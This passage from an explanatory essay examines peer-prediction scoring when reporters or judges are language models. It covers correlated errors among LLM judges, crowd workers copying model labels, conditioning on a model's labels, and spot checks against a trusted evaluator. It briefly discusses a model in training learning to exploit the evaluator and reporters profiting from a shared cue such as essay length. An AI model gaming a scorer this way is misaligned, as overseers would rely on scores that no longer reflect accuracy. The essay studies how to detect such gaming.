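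She should also repeat the tests for lost content and manipulation on the kind of reports she plans to score. If she plans to train a model on the score, she can first train it on a task with known answers and track both its score and its accuracy. If the score keeps rising after accuracy stops improving, that suggests the model is learning to exploit the evaluator.

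## Reporters that make the same mistakes

Every scheme that scores one report against another treats agreement beyond chance as a sign that both reporters know something about the item. But in the binary games, reporters who followed a shared cue earned more than honest ones. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share misconceptions as well as cues.

### Paying for the length of an essay

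Suppose half of a set of essays are good, half are long, and length has nothing to do with quality. Two reporters label the long essays "good" without reading them. Each misjudges the length of 5% of the essays. Their labels match on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of essays, but their labels on two different essays match only half the time. Correlated agreement scores each reporter by the difference, which is 0.405. Two honest readers who are right 80% of the time would each score only 0.18.

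The subtraction doesn't help here, because these labels vary from essay to essay just as honest ones do. A reporter who starts reading the essays while the other still judges by length scores 0, because quality and length are unrelated. Judging by length is therefore an equilibrium, and it scores more than twice as much as honest reporting.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem is general. If reporters can see more than one thing about each item, no scheme that uses only their reports and doesn't need to know the prior can guarantee that the honest equilibrium pays everyone the most. The operator can't tell the signal she wants from an irrelevant one, such as a restaurant's decor or the number of grammatical mistakes in an essay. People might report the irrelevant signal to save effort.

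### How often models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among the 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

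One way to express the cost of shared errors is to ask how many independent reporters a panel is worth. If $n$ reporters' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the answer is roughly

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but would have all been wrong on fewer than one if their errors had been independent.

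*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared older small models with recent leading ones as judges. Each model picked the better response in the same 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for models that grade other models.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
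| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six leading and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Stronger models look more alike in the two leaderboard studies too. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by 2 percentage points, while one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model raised it by more than 5 points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Its measure of similarity subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, and it still rose with accuracy.

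But a faulty answer key could produce the same pattern. Suppose 3% of the answers in a two-option key are wrong, and two models make independent errors on 5% of questions. Both models will usually be marked wrong where the key is wrong, which gives their measured errors a correlation of 0.33. If the models instead err on 35% of questions, the correlation is only 0.01. Hossain and colleagues saw little change when they corrupted up to 10% of their labels, but they report this for the small models, where one would expect little change.

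*FinGREAT* (2026) leaves the same question open for two of the newest models. On 483 passages from financial documents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each made 35 errors and shared 27 of them. If their errors were independent, they would share only two or three. The paper lists training data, model behaviour and ambiguous passages as possible causes. Some of the similarity is surely real. In Kohli's experiment, half of the errors on items that every model failed came from seeing a contradiction where there was none, which looks like a shared habit. It is still uncertain how much more alike the strongest models are in their genuine mistakes.

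### Crowd workers who secretly use a model

If the operator knows where the unwanted agreement comes from, she can correct for it. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, consider workers who are supposed to label items themselves but may copy a language model's labels. The requester has a model label the same items, then scores each worker as follows:

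1. A program picks an item the worker labelled and adds 1 if a peer's label for it matches.
2. It picks a second item to which the requester's model gave the same label as the first, and subtracts 1 if the worker's label for the first item matches the peer's label for the second.
3. It averages the result over many such pairs.

This is correlated agreement within groups of items that the model labels alike. In the essay example, the requester would measure length herself and compare long essays only with long ones. If her measurements are exact, the two length readers match no more often on the same essay than on different ones, so they earn 0. If she misjudges 5% of lengths, they earn 0.077. Honest readers still earn 0.18 in both cases. Once she misjudges more than about 13%, judging by length again earns more than honesty.

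With honest workers, the expected score is

$$\tfrac12\sum_z \Pr(z)\sum_{a,b}\bigl|\Pr(a,b\mid z)-\Pr(a\mid z)\Pr(b\mid z)\bigr|,$$

where $z$ is the requester's model label, and $a$ and $b$ are the two workers' labels. Zhang and colleagues call this quantity, without the factor of one half, conditioned mutual information. It measures how much two workers' labels have in common beyond what the model's label explains.

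Their main theorem has two conditions. Once the requester's label is known, a copied label must add almost no information about the truth. Once the truth is known as well, two workers' copied labels must be almost independent. No strategy can then beat honesty by more than a bound that depends on how far the labels are from meeting these conditions exactly. The bound is loose. With two labels and deviations of 0.02 in each probability, it is 0.56, but honest reports in the essay example have a conditioned mutual information of only 0.36, so the theorem guarantees nothing there.

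A weaker condition is enough for *naive strategies*, in which a worker answers some items honestly and copies or guesses the rest. After conditioning, two honest workers must have more in common than two copiers, or a copier and an honest worker, do. The condition doesn't cover a worker who judges every item and then combines that judgement with the model's, for example by answering "no" only when both judgements are "no". Zhang and colleagues construct a case where combining judgements this way earns more than honesty.

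They tested the conditions on two datasets. In one, five people labelled each of 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, two ordinary labellers and two experts compared pairs of model responses to 10,461 prompts. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, supplied the copied labels. The strong conditions failed because even labels from separate runs of one model stayed correlated after conditioning on a third run. The weaker condition held in almost every case if the requester used the same model as the copiers. The exception was GPT-4 on the preference data, where the conditioned mutual information was 0.256 between two copiers and 0.225 between two people.

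Zhang and colleagues then replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied a model, up to 20% guessed at random, and up to 20% mostly gave the most common label. The table shows how often a genuine worker outscored a cheater when the copiers used GPT-4. 90% of the simulated crowds exceeded the figure in brackets. The *error-rate model* is a standard method for estimating each worker's reliability from the pattern of agreement.

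| Labels | Correlated agreement | Error-rate model | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 84% (75%) | 81% (70%) | 85% (81%) |
| Offensive | 92% (88%) | 89% (82%) | 94% (91%) |
| Toxic | 89% (83%) | 85% (79%) | 91% (87%) |
| Preferred response | 70% (43%) | 68% (41%) | 85% (77%) |

Conditioning helped most where the ordinary methods could mistake good workers for cheaters. On the preference data with GPT-3.5 copiers, however, the error-rate model did better, reaching 96% compared with 91% for the conditioned score. In most cases, labelling half of the items with the model was enough to beat plain correlated agreement.

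The largest gain came on the one dataset where the weaker condition had failed. This is probably because at most a fifth of the workers copied, so the program usually compared a copier with someone who didn't.

### When every reporter is a model

That protection disappears if all the reporters are models, because every comparison is between reporters that may share a source. The operator may also not know the source. Zhang and colleagues suggest conditioning on several candidate models in turn and keeping each worker's lowest score. This worked when cheaters chose between two models, but the requester had labels from both models. When she conditioned on a model other than the one a copier used, much more of the correlation often remained.

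Conditioning can also remove knowledge along with shared error. Suppose two models judge essay quality correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, and the operator conditions on a third model that is equally good. Their score falls from 0.405 to 0.077, as it did for the length readers. Three good judges of quality produce the same pattern of reports as three good judges of length, so no calculation on the reports alone can tell the two groups apart. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by treating human judgement as the standard, but warn that their method could reward the wrong correlations if models become much better than people. An operator who has only models has no comparable reason to trust the agreement left after conditioning.

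She can still remove a cue that she can name and measure, such as length. She can also remove the contents of an abstract by conditioning on a synopsis. *CARE* (2026) tries to find unnamed influences in the judges' scores by separating hidden factors that affect many judges from links between individual judges. This requires an assumption about the judges' quality, because the scores alone don't show whether a hidden factor is quality or length. Kohli found that more conventional ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct labels.

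### Changing the panel, the evidence or the payment

Choosing models from different companies may do little to reduce shared mistakes. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small one was only 0.07. Adding the small models doubled the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to, but its majority vote was still less accurate than that of the best three models alone. Small models may be more useful as peers in a payment scheme than as voters, because they are less likely to repeat, and so reward, a mistake that leading models share. But they would also provide a weaker incentive. By the formula for correlated agreement, a reporter that is right 92% of the time earns 0.35 with an equally good peer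 and 0.13 with one that is right 66% of the time. A small model may also rely more on cues such as length.

Giving reporters different evidence can keep them from relying on the same cue. If one reporter reads the essay and the other reads a fixed-length summary, they can't both judge by the essay's length. Suppose the summary lets the second reporter judge quality correctly 70% of the time. Honest reporters then earn 0.12 instead of 0.18, but a reporter who judges by length earns nothing. Different evidence can't remove a misconception that both models apply to whatever they read. The evidence also has to differ in substance. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found that judges with different prompt styles shared errors as much as judges with the same style.

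Keeping the reporters apart is not enough to prevent shared mistakes either. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) describes groups of models working on a logic puzzle. Hiding the other members' answers eliminated the consensus among ordinary chat models but barely reduced it among reasoning models. On a reworded version of the puzzle, the models agreed almost completely, but mostly on wrong answers.

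The most dependable remedy is to check some answers against a trusted evaluator. Gao and colleagues compare two ways to do this. Both reward agreement with the evaluator on the checked items, but one gives a flat reward on the rest and the other uses peer prediction. They prove that the flat reward needs fewer checks than every applicable peer-prediction scheme they know of. Suppose the evaluator is right 80% of the time, and careful reading takes effort equivalent to 0.02 in score. A careful reader matches the evaluator on 68% of essays and a reporter who judges by length on 50%, so with the flat reward, careful reading is worthwhile once the operator checks 11% of the essays. If she rewards correlated agreement on the rest instead, she must check about 60% before honesty earns everyone more than judging by length.

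*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that the proof assumes perfectly correlated low-effort signals, but accepts that such signals are common and that the criticism may still be strong. In the example here, the flat payment still needs far fewer checks even though the readers who judge by length disagree on almost a tenth of the essays. A model in training doesn't need to be compensated for the effort of reading, but peer scores on the unchecked items could still push its weights towards the cue.

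An operator who keeps a peer scheme should check some of the items that all the reporters agree on, because a peer score can't expose a mistake that everyone makes. In Kohli's panel, 100 such checks would have found about nine wrong verdicts, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.
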